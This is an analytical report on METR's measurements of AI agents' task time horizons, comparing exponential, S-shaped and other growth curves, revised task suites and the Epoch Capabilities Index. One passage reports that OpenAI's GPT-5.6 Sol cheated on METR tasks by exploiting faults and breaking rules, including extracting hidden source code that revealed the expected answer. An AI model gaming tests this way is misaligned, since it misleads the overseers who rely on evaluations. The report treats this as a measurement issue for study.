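The match at 191 days is good evidence that growth from 2023 to early 2025 was not wildly different from the average of the earlier years. It's weaker evidence of steady growth in between, because it compares one line with only three older models, including GPT-2. A burst around GPT-4 with slower growth before and after would produce almost as good a match.

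### What the revised tasks changed

For TH1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. Most of the removals and changes dealt with confusing instructions, faulty scoring, or tasks that an agent could pass by exploiting a loophole. METR then re-estimated 14 of the 33 models that had TH1 horizons. It left out GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 because they would have needed substantial changes to the scaffold.

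In TH1.1, the two versions of GPT-4 from 2023 have horizons of 3.5 and 3.6 minutes. Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024, is at about 4 minutes, and the GPT-4 Turbo of April 2024 is at about 3. TH1.1 therefore shows no clear progress for thirteen months, then a rise to 38 minutes over the next eight. The pattern is weaker in TH1, which shows some growth during 2023 and a less steep rise in 2024.

This flat stretch also appears on the original HCAST tasks, where the April 2024 GPT-4 Turbo passed 23%, the same share as the first GPT-4 a year earlier, so the new tasks alone did not create it. But Nguyen and Fithian suggest that jumps between 2 and 30 minutes should be interpreted differently from jumps elsewhere on the scale, so a flat stretch in minutes may not be equally flat in ability.

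The switch of testing software, from METR's own Vivaria to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute, cannot explain the drop in the March 2023 GPT-4, because METR ran that model on the new tasks with the old software before OpenAI withdrew it. GPT-4o is a less clear case. METR measured it with every combination of tasks and software:

| GPT-4o's horizon | Old software | New software |
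|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 9.2 minutes (4.2–18.1) | 6.0 minutes (2.8–12.4) |
| New tasks | 6 minutes (3–12) | 5 minutes (3–10) |

Changing either the tasks or the software alone cut the estimate by about a third, and changing both cut it only slightly more. METR found that GPT-4o did significantly better on the old tasks with the old software, and thinks the model was somewhat sensitive to its scaffold and prompts.

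The revision affected the long-run and recent doubling times very differently. All the windows below end with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, so these figures include nearly a year of growth after o1.

| Window | TH1 doubling time | TH1.1 doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to November 2025 | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days, using TH1 for models before 2023 |
| 2023 to November 2025 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
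| 2024 to November 2025 | 109 days | 89 days |

The long-run figure barely changed, but this is only limited reassurance because both long-run trends start from the same three estimates. METR had no new estimates for the three oldest models, so it combined their old estimates with the new ones for later models. The combined series fits a straight line slightly less well than the old one.

The doubling time since 2023, by contrast, is about a fifth shorter in TH1.1. GPT-4's estimates fell, while those for the models of 2025 rose, including a 55% rise for GPT-5. The two confidence intervals overlap, but they include the variation expected if METR drew a completely new set of tasks each time, whereas most of TH1's tasks are also in TH1.1. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and so measure a slightly different trend.

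The faster trend also fails the backward check. Halving GPT-4's revised horizon of 3.5 minutes for every 131 days back in time gives just under one second for GPT-3, about a ninth of what METR measured. The same calculation gives 31 seconds for GPT-3.5, close to the measured 36. On the revised tasks, the horizon therefore appears to have grown faster since 2023 than before GPT-3.5, which is not what METR concluded from TH1 in early 2025. Part of the difference comes from the longer period of data, because TH1's own trend to November 2025 gives 4.5 seconds for GPT-3, half the measured value.

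METR calculated these doubling times before it corrected the regularization mistake, which had made strong models' 50% horizons too long. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the mistake also tended to make weak models' horizons too short. Both errors exaggerate growth, so the corrected doubling times should be somewhat longer. The effect is probably small, because even if every recent horizon fell by the full 20%, the trend since 2023 would lose about a third of a doubling out of seven or eight. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any choice in the analysis, and the revised estimates for GPT-4 illustrate this.

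### A doubling time worked by hand

None of the figures since 2023 or since 2024 in TH1.1 is a growth rate for 2023 and 2024 themselves, because they all include 2025. A simple way to get one is to take a model from each year and divide the days between them by the number of doublings:

*d* = days between releases / log₂(later horizon / earlier horizon)

The November 2023 GPT-4 and o1 came out 395 days apart. In TH1, their horizons are 8.5 and 41.1 minutes, a ratio of 4.84. That is 2.27 doublings in 395 days, or one every 174 days. In TH1.1, the horizons are 3.6 and 38 minutes, a ratio of 10.6. That is 3.40 doublings, or one every 116 days.

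Other pairs give quite different answers:

| First model | Last model | Days apart | Doubling time in TH1 | Doubling time in TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 588 | 240 days | 234 days |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | o1 | 632 | 216 days | 184 days |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 351 | 195 days | 142 days |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | o1 | 395 | 174 days | 116 days |

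The longest doubling time is about twice the shortest, although all eight describe the same two years. Moving the start from March to November 2023 changes the doubling time most in TH1.1, because it removes eight months in which the horizon hardly changed. Those eight months alone would imply a doubling time of 16 years in TH1.1 and about one year in TH1. Neither figure is reliable, because the difference between the horizons of the two GPT-4 versions is small compared with the uncertainty in them.

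Uncertainty about a single model's horizon has a similar effect. If o1's TH1 horizon stays at 41.1 minutes and the November GPT-4's moves from the bottom to the top of its interval, the doubling time rises from 118 to 292 days. This range somewhat overstates the uncertainty, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks would shift both models' horizons in the same direction.

Using all seven models of 2023 and 2024 in the first table makes the result less dependent on its endpoints. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of their horizons gives a doubling time of about 227 days in TH1 and 188 days in TH1.1. Both are fairly close to METR's original long-run figure of 212 days. The much faster rates come from estimates that start in late 2023 or early 2024, after most of the flat stretch.

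## Whether an exponential fits better than other curves

A doubling time summarises growth well only if the growth is exponential, and METR's estimates are uneven enough that growth could have followed another curve. This section compares five growth curves. In the formulas below, *h* is the time horizon and *t* is a model's release date (in the success curve, *t* is the length of a task). The other letters are parameters to estimate from the data.

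| Growth curve | Formula | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | *h* = *a* + *bt* | The horizon gains the same number of minutes every year |
| Exponential | *h* = *h*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*) | The horizon doubles every *d* days |
| Hyperbolic | *h* = *a*/(*T* − *t*) | Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the horizon becomes infinite at date *T* |
| S-shaped | *h* = *C*/(1 + *e*^(−*k*(*t* − *m*))) | Growth is almost exponential at first, adds the most minutes per day at the turning point *m*, and levels off at the ceiling *C* |
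| Exponential with a break | *h* = *h*₁ × 2^((*t* − *b*)/*d*), with a different *d* before and after date *b* | The horizon has one doubling time until *b* and another afterwards |

An AI system would have an infinite time horizon if it could complete at least half of the tasks that experts can do, however long the tasks were, because its success rate would never fall below 50%. Kwa and colleagues point out that if anyone builds such a system, the long-run trend will have been faster than exponential.

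The choice of curve matters most for forecasts. Kwa and colleagues extended their exponential and expected a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. An S-curve with a ceiling of a few hours would never reach 167 hours.

For 2020 to 2024, a rough way to compare the first three curves is to force each one through the TH1 horizons of GPT-3 and o1 and see what it gives for the models in between:

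| Model | Measured | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36 seconds | 16 minutes | 83 seconds | 15 seconds |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 25 minutes | 4.8 minutes | 23 seconds |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 31 minutes | 10.7 minutes | 37 seconds |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 29.6 minutes | 40 minutes | 35 minutes | 4.9 minutes |

The straight line is far too high in the early years, and the hyperbola is far too low for everything after GPT-3.5 because nearly all its growth comes at the end. The hyperbola also reaches infinity on 11 December 2024, six days after o1's release. The exponential is off by a factor of 2.3 for GPT-3.5 but by less than 1.3 for the other three models.

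### METR's comparison

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the first version of METR's study, fitted linear, hyperbolic and exponential curves to the horizons of the frontier models released since 2019. The linear and hyperbolic curves fitted poorly. The exponential's R² varied with the exact data and method but was at least 0.96. R² here is the share of the variation in the logarithms of the horizons that a curve accounts for, so a perfect fit would score 1.

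They decided against curves with more parameters because they had only eleven frontier models and an exponential fit them well with just two parameters. They thought a more flexible curve would probably fit the noise. One such curve is the double exponential, whose growth rate itself rises exponentially. It can approximate an ordinary exponential as closely as one likes, so it will never fit the existing data worse, whether or not it predicts better.

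They set S-shaped growth aside because its early part looks very much like an exponential. With no sign of growth levelling off, they considered it "essentially impossible" to predict when a plateau would come, if at all. This is a reason not to estimate a ceiling, but it isn't evidence that none exists.

A high R² is also weaker evidence for a steady growth rate than it seems. Suppose a horizon doubles once a year for three years and then twice a year for three more. The cumulative number of doublings, counted yearly from the start, is 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 9. A straight line fitted to these points has an R² of 0.97, even though the growth rate doubled halfway through. METR's R² rules out linear growth in minutes, but it therefore cannot rule out a large change in the growth rate.

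S-curves are even harder to exclude. The next table compares an exponential with an S-curve that starts out the same but has a ceiling of ten hours:

| Exponential | S-curve with a ten-hour ceiling | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 1% |
| 41 minutes | 38 minutes | 6% |
| 5 hours | 3 hours 20 minutes | 33% |
| 10 hours | 5 hours | 50% |
| 20 hours | 6 hours 40 minutes | 67% |

No analysis of models up to the end of 2024 could have distinguished an exponential from an S-curve with a ten-hour ceiling. When the exponential reaches o1's horizon of 41 minutes, the S-curve is 6% lower, while METR's uncertainty intervals for single models extend a factor of two in either direction. The S-curve falls a factor of two below the exponential only at its turning point.

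### The S-curve of Ge, Bastani and Bastani

With another year of data available by early 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a preprint dated 9 February, that the data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a single S-curve to the TH1 horizons of 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025. The curve's turning point was 6 June 2025, so on this fit growth had already begun to level off.

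They presented this as a correction to METR, which they said had dismissed a plateau because its own S-curve had a turning point far in the future. In its 2025 appendix, METR gave no date for a turning point and argued that nobody could estimate one from the data available at the time.

Over the last fourteen months of the data, the time horizons look more linear than exponential. A straight line from o1-preview (22 minutes) to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (173 minutes) gives 97 minutes for o3, while an exponential between the same two models gives 62. METR measured 94. An S-curve also fits this period well because it is nearly straight around its inflection point.

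Ge and colleagues' S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. The square roots give a typical miss of about 5 minutes for the S-curve and 18 for the exponential. Ge and colleagues say the comparison isn't fair, because they chose their curve to minimise errors in minutes, while METR chose its curve to minimise errors in the logarithm of the minutes.

Errors in minutes mostly measure how well a curve fits the models of 2025, while errors on a logarithmic scale give older models much more weight. A curve that is 10% off for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max misses by 17 minutes, which adds about 300 to the sum of squared errors. A curve that puts the first GPT-4's time horizon at zero misses by 5.4 minutes, which adds 29. On a logarithmic scale, the first error is about a seventh of a doubling and the second is infinite.

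The S-curve fits 2025 closely but misses 2020 to 2023 by factors of ten to a thousand or more. METR measured time horizons of 94 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 109 minutes for xAI's Grok 4 in July, which suggests about 103 minutes at the curve's turning point on 6 June. An S-curve's ceiling is twice its value at the turning point, so the ceiling is about three and a half hours. To reproduce the published error with that ceiling and turning point, the curve needs an early doubling time of about 87 days. Such a curve puts the first GPT-4 at about 20 seconds instead of 5.4 minutes, and GPT-3 at about 1/200 of a second instead of 9 seconds.

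Refitting the exponential to minimise errors in minutes on the same models lowers its mean squared error from 340 to below 100. The S-curve's error is still lower, but it has three parameters instead of two, and both errors are calculated on the data used to fit the curves.

### Growth as a product of two technologies

Ge and colleagues also offered a reason to expect a plateau. They treat reasoning, meaning the training of models to work through long chains of intermediate steps, as a separate technology that multiplies the ability of the underlying base model:

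*h* = γ₁ × *base*(*t*) × (1 + γ₂ × *reasoning*(*t*))

The two γs set the size of each contribution, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning. In the main version, *base* and *reasoning* are both S-curves. A new S-curve can then rise as an old one flattens, so the total may look like one long exponential.

Their theorem covers a simplified case, the product of *k* S-curves with evenly spaced turning points:

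*f*(*x*) = σ(*x* − α) × σ(*x* − 2α) × … × σ(*x* − *k*α), with α at least 2

An S-curve grows like *e*^*x* well before its turning point and hardly grows well past it. The growth rate of the product is therefore roughly the number of technologies that have not reached their turning points. With three technologies, the product grows roughly like *e*^(3*x*) at first, then like *e*^(2*x*), then like *e*^*x*, and then levels off. The theorem gives bounds for each phase, and after the last turning point the product stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the full ceiling.

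On a logarithmic chart, this simplified product can only bend downwards, because every technology contributes its full growth from the beginning and later stops contributing. Unlike the fitted model, it cannot produce a speed-up like the one in METR's estimates for 2024. The "1 +" in the fitted model's formula makes this possible, because it lets reasoning add almost nothing at first and then a lot. The theorem shows how a series of technologies could end in a plateau, but it doesn't describe the curve that Ge and colleagues fitted.

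They fitted the product model to the models' passes and failures on METR's tasks, and got a turning point of 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The second date was more than six months after their newest model, and at most seven of the 15 models could reason. They also tried the model with other shapes in place of the S-curves:

| Fit | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
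| Single S-curve | 27 |
| Product of S-curves | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Product of flexible curves (splines) | 512 |
| Product of exponentials | 2,875 |

Ge and colleagues conclude that, within their product model, S-shaped growth is more plausible than exponential growth. The bottom row is a reason for caution about that conclusion. The product of exponentials becomes an ordinary exponential if reasoning's contribution is close to zero, so it should be able to match METR's curve. But its error is over eight times as large, which suggests that much of the difference comes from how Ge and colleagues fitted the model and from the choice to score it in minutes.

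They concede that the product assumption needs more support and that using two components is a simplification. They also call continued exponential growth plausible, and say they aim to show how fragile the forecasts are.

METR still considers an S-curve a poor fit because it has seen no sign of the growth slowing down. It says so on the web page where it posts new horizons, which it opened three days before the date of the preprint and has updated since. METR adds that when the data cover only the left side of an S-curve, small differences in them can lead to "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings. Ge and colleagues would dispute that the data cover only the left side, and newer models can help to decide whether they do.

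### What later models show

| Model | Released | TH1 horizon | TH1.1 horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes (28–94) | 60 minutes (32–106) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 minutes (48–165) | 121 minutes (74–201) |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 109 minutes (48–235) | not re-estimated |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 minutes (68–281) | 214 minutes (117–480) |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 173 minutes (81–411) | not re-estimated |
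| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 minutes (110–1,268) | 320 minutes (170–729) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | not estimated | about 12 hours (5.3–66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 2026 | not estimated | at least 16 hours (8.5–55) |

The 2025 figures come from METR's January 2026 revision, before it corrected the regularization mistake.

Claude Opus 4.5 came out in the same month as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the last model in the S-curve's data. Its TH1 horizon of 289 minutes, almost five hours, is well above the S-curve's ceiling of three and a half hours. METR had added the model to its public estimates in December 2025, seven weeks before the preprint's date. This estimate alone would not have ruled out the ceiling, because its interval starts below two hours. But it shows how much the fitted ceiling depended on where the data stopped.

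Opus 4.6's estimated horizon is more than three times the ceiling and Mythos Preview's is more than four times, but both estimates come from the revised tasks, on which recent models tend to score higher. The comparison is fairer if the ceiling is put on the same scale. In TH1.1, o3 and GPT-5 have horizons of 121 and 214 minutes, which suggests a horizon of about 160 minutes on 6 June 2025 and a ceiling of a little over five hours. Opus 4.6's estimated horizon is still more than twice that ceiling.

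Opus 4.6 alone is not quite conclusive, because its horizon is so uncertain. The estimate falls to 7 hours 11 minutes without METR's public tasks. METR (2026) adjusted for noise in the human times and got estimates from about 5 to 8 hours, depending on the method and the tasks. The lowest is close to the rescaled ceiling. Mythos Preview is much stronger evidence, since even the bottom of its interval, 8.5 hours, is well above the ceiling.

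These two models rule out the single S-curve with a turning point in June 2025, but not S-shaped growth in general. An S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours would be within 2% of an exponential at a horizon of 16 hours, and nothing in METR's data counts against it.

The long-run exponential, with its seven-month doubling time, also underestimated time horizons in early 2026, though by much less than the S-curve did. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, a researcher now at METR, reviewed a forecast she had published on 14 January. Extending the trend from 2019 to 2025 gave a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours for the end of 2026. She raised this to 24 hours in case growth had sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and METR's estimate for Mythos Preview followed in May. Cotra does not take the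 12 hours literally, but she concluded that her forecast had been much too low.

### Where the task suite runs out

METR's tasks stop at 30 hours, so they now show the shape of growth less reliably than they did in 2024. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering December to February, already described the expanded suite as nearly saturated. If METR kept using it, the measured horizons could level off because the suite has no harder tasks, so a plateau around 16 to 30 hours would not show whether growth had slowed.

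The forecast of the product model, a version of the plateau hypothesis, stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and only then flattens, so Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview came too early to test its main claim. Their time horizons were above its forecast, but they were also above METR's exponential. Testing the claim requires results from after June 2026. An S-curve is at half its ceiling at its turning point, so if base ability had nearly stopped growing by then, under the product model the horizon could little more than double.

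METR's evaluations from that period give few usable numbers. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to quickly find an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved, and METR could not establish a limit. METR judged the results consistent with progress roughly on trend, which is much less precise than a time horizon.

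Also in June, METR (2026) started a normal TH1.1 measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but found that the result depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model had cheated by exploiting a fault or breaking the task's rules. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. Counting such runs as passes rather than failures makes the horizon longer, so a point for this model on the growth curve would partly reflect the scoring rule.

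In September, METR (2026) considered Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Anthropic's earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results. METR based this judgement mainly on a single task, speeding up the training of a small language model, and on information from Anthropic.

METR published new estimates on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title also includes the words "are getting harder to measure". According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, the new plot includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did less well on tasks that require judgement.

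This counts against the product model's fitted dates, at least for work that a program can check. The broader hypothesis is harder to refute, because Ge and colleagues expect a plateau only if no further breakthrough arrives. Supporters can attribute continued growth to a third technology, so to make the hypothesis testable, they would have to say in advance what would count as a breakthrough.

Errors in the recorded human completion times matter less for the choice of curve. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's analysis while treating the length of each task as uncertain, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons changed much more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3. It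 remains untested whether METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and growth among recent models was faster than it appears.

### Whether the rate changed in 2024

A break in the growth rate is a different hypothesis from a plateau, and one can test for it using only the models of 2023 and 2024. METR has not done this formally. Kwa and colleagues left for future work a change-point analysis, which tests whether two growth rates fit a series significantly better than one.

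The seven main models of those years allow a rough version, which compares the earlier straight-line fit with a line that bends once, at whatever date fits best:

| | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time with one rate | 227 days | 188 days |
| Typical miss with one rate | a factor of 1.3 | a factor of 1.5 |
| Best date for a break | May 2024 | March 2024 |
| Doubling time before the break | about 410 days | almost no growth |
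| Doubling time after the break | about 110 days | about 85 days |
| Typical miss with a break | a factor of 1.14 | a factor of 1.14 |

The bend always improves the fit, because it adds two parameters. A standard F-test estimates that noise around a single line would produce an improvement at least this large about one time in seven for TH1 and one in 25 for TH1.1. The original tasks are therefore compatible with one steady rate, while the revised tasks favour a change in spring 2024.

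The evidence for a break is weaker than even the one-in-25 figure implies. The test assumes independent errors, but all seven models attempted much the same tasks. People had also noticed the rise in 2024 before anyone tested for it, and a test is less convincing when the same data prompted the hypothesis. The rate before the break is estimated from only two models, both from 2023, and their horizons are uncertain.

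The scale may also have exaggerated the rise. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult tasks of each length are for AI models, instead of assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. In TH1.1, the time horizon rose from about 4 minutes to 38 in 2024, mostly within the 2-to-30-minute range, so a small gain in ability could have produced a large increase in minutes.

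This explains the rise better than the thirteen months before it, when the horizon stayed at 3 or 4 minutes. Where difficulty barely increases with task length, even slow progress should lengthen the horizon noticeably, so the lack of growth suggests that ability on these tasks was hardly improving. Steady progress in ability would not produce a flat period followed by a sudden rise.

Later models give good evidence that growth after 2024 was faster than the long-run average. If the rise in 2024 had been only noise or an effect of the range where doublings are easier, growth in minutes should have slowed once horizons passed 30 minutes. Instead, the TH1.1 horizon rose from 38 minutes for o1 to 320 for Opus 4.5, doubling about every 115 days, even though Nguyen and Fithian find that each doubling is harder to achieve in that range.

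The evidence about when the faster growth began is much weaker. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. On those figures, most of the change came in 2025. METR's TH1 estimate for 2024 alone was 104 days, which would put the change a year earlier.

Results from models released in 2025 and 2026 are consistent with several accounts of 2023 and 2024. The horizon's growth rate may have changed permanently in early 2024. Alternatively, the horizon of frontier models may have stalled after GPT-4, caught up with the old trend during 2024, and begun to grow faster only in 2025. A smooth acceleration since 2020 fits less well, because each doubling would have been quicker than the last. Instead, the horizon rose quickly up to GPT-4, slowly for a year, and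 then quickly again.

More data on models from 2023 would distinguish these curves better than data on any number of new models. METR could run the models from that period that are still available on more tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, but OpenAI has withdrawn the first GPT-4 and o1-preview.

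## Whether other scales and other tasks show the same growth

The growth curves so far all measure autonomy by how many minutes METR's tasks take humans, and nearly all of those tasks are software work. Minutes are only one possible scale, and a trend that is straight on one scale can curve on another. Agents may also have improved at a different pace on work that METR's tasks don't cover.

How fast a horizon grows depends partly on how strongly human time predicts success. In METR's formula, a model's odds of success on a task are (*h*/*t*)^β. If a better model has *k* times the odds on every task, its horizon is *k*^(1/β) times as long. Here is what that means for a model with twice its predecessor's odds:

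| β | Effect on the odds of making a task twice as long | Growth in the horizon when all odds double |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Halves them | 2 times |
| 0.5 | Cuts them by 29% | 4 times |
| 0.2 | Cuts them by 13% | 32 times |
| 0.1 | Cuts them by 7% | 1,024 times |

On METR's tasks, β is usually between about 0.8 and 1, so doubling a model's odds of success roughly doubles its horizon. On tasks where length barely affects difficulty, a modest improvement in a model can lengthen its horizon enormously.

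### Measuring difficulty instead of minutes

METR's success curve assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty, whether a task grows from one minute to two or from four hours to eight. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption when they reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 revised tasks. Their main statistical model has two parts:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* − β*θ*

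*θ* = *f*(log *t*) + family effect + task effect

Here *a* is an AI model's ability and *θ* is a task's difficulty. The function *f* converts the time a human takes on a task into difficulty. It can never fall as tasks get longer, but the data otherwise determine its shape. The two effects allow a task, or its whole family, to be harder or easier than *f* predicts from its length. If *f* were a straight line and both effects were zero, this would be METR's success curve with the same slope for every model.

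The estimated *f* is close to straight except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. Most frontier models of 2023 and 2024 had horizons in that range. Because difficulty hardly rises there, a tenfold rise in horizon within the range takes less improvement than one above it.

The flat stretch may come partly from how people spend their time on short tasks. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If some tasks have longer instructions, their recorded times will be longer even though the work is no harder for a model. Nobody has tested whether this accounts for the flat stretch.

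To check that the flexible curve was not just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted their models to four of the groups, and predicted the results on the fifth. They repeated this with each group left out in turn and scored the predictions in 12 ways. Both of their flexible models beat the shared-slope version of METR's method on all 12 scores. The shared-slope version had itself beaten METR's standard version on 11 of them.

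Much of the improvement in prediction came from the six GPT-4-era models, which have horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of their new horizons fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For most individual models, however, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

The ability scores are more reassuring for METR. After rescaling, they match the logarithms of METR's horizons for frontier models almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and better than the horizons from the same flexible model do. A model's ability score depends on its results across the whole suite, which limits the effect of the flat stretch. METR's straight-line assumption had a similar effect because it spread the flat stretch's influence over all task lengths. METR's plot may therefore record general ability on these tasks better than it records the exact task length, in minutes, at which a model succeeds half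 the time.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth METR observed. Neither they nor METR used release dates to estimate the horizons, so the estimation method cannot have built in the trend. But the growth is exponential only when measured in minutes. It is roughly linear on the ability scale, where equal steps have the same effect on a model's odds of success. The two descriptions agree as long as difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Nguyen and Fithian warn that this may not hold for tasks longer than the current maximum of 30 hours. Another stretch where difficulty rises unusually slowly or quickly would change the growth rate in minutes even if ability kept improving at the same pace.

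### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A second scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines scores from many benchmarks and does not depend on how long tasks take humans. The research group Epoch AI publishes it, and its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain, Atanasov and colleagues, 2025).

No single benchmark can cover several years of progress, because early models score near zero on the hard ones and later models score near 100% on the easy ones. The index gets around this by using models that took more than one test. Suppose models A and B both took an easy exam, and models B and C both took a hard one. B's two scores show how much harder the second exam is, which makes it possible to compare A with C even though they never took the same test. In the underlying formula, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

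σ(*s* × (*C* − *D*))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *s* sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A computer estimates all three from the table of scores. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI stretches the scale to put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The method uses no information about release dates or computing power, yet Ho and colleagues found that capability rose roughly in a straight line over time. This is compatible with METR's exponential. Adding a fixed amount to *C* multiplies the odds on a given benchmark by a fixed factor, in the same way that doubling a horizon multiplies the odds on a given task. The index therefore behaves like the logarithm of a horizon. When Epoch AI launched it, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's horizon, or

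horizon ratio ≈ 2^(gain in points / 5)

An early analysis by Epoch AI covered 149 models released from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of which had the highest score to date on release. When a line with one bend was fitted to these 17 scores, the best fit put the bend at 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it. If 5 points equal one doubling of the time horizon, those rates correspond to doubling every 219 days and every 118 days. The first is close to METR's original long-run estimate of 212 days, and the second is in the range of METR's estimates for 2024 and 2025.

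The conversion rate came from METR's horizons in the first place, so some agreement is guaranteed. A better test is whether the same rate works for different periods:

| From | To | Gain in points | Doublings at 5 points each | Doublings in TH1 | Doublings in TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 (March 2023) | 7.2 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | about −0.2 |
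| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | o1 | 15.0 | 3.0 | 2.6 | about 3.7 |
| o1 | GPT-5 | 7.7 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.5 |

(METR did not re-estimate GPT-3.5, so the TH1.1 figure in the first row uses its old horizon.)

The two middle rows support the uneven pattern in METR's revised estimates. The frontier score on the index hardly changed in the thirteen months after GPT-4, then rose by 15 points in the next eight, so the stall was not peculiar to METR's tasks. It could still be smaller than it looks. The 2025 analysis gave GPT-4 an interval from 115 to 133, so the model's true score could be several points below its estimate.

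The first row doesn't show whether METR overestimated the jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. GPT-3.5's interval runs from 104 to 122, so even if GPT-4's score were exact, the gap could correspond to anything from 0.7 to 4.3 doublings. Epoch AI advises caution about all the scores before 2023. It also left 2020 and most of 2021 out of the index, because only two models from 2019 and 2020 had enough benchmark results. METR's own evidence is thinnest for the same period.

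The date of the bend is also uncertain, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024. The growth rate after it was probably between 1.3 and 3.1 times the rate before. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, the bent line did better than a single straight line in about 90% of samples by one standard criterion and about 80% by a stricter one.

That analysis compared only straight and bent lines. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tried eight growth curves on four measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's revised horizon, a combined mathematics score, and WeirdML V2, a set of machine learning problems. It fitted each curve to earlier models and scored its predictions for later ones. Progress had sped up on the first three measures. Two separate straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with reasoning models starting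 higher and improving two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. Since a straight line in the logarithm of the horizon is an exponential, the speed-up means that METR's horizon has grown faster than a single exponential since 2023.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. A model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained models for such conditions. Its results also cover only about a year before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers have concentrated their training. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence of a general speed-up than agreement among three unrelated measures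 would be.

Epoch AI estimated in a September 2026 update that the frontier of reasoning models had risen 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. Only two of the 13 models on the faster trend line, o1-mini and o1, came out in 2024, so most of the evidence for the faster rate comes from after the period this report covers.

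The index can show a change of pace but not whether growth is exponential. Replacing every score *C* with 2^(*C*/5) would turn the straight line into an exponential without changing the order of the models or any of the predictions. Epoch AI says that absolute values and slopes mean nothing by themselves and that only relative changes in slope are informative. Even this depends on the formula being right, because the formula makes a step from 100 to 110 equal to a step from 140 to 150.

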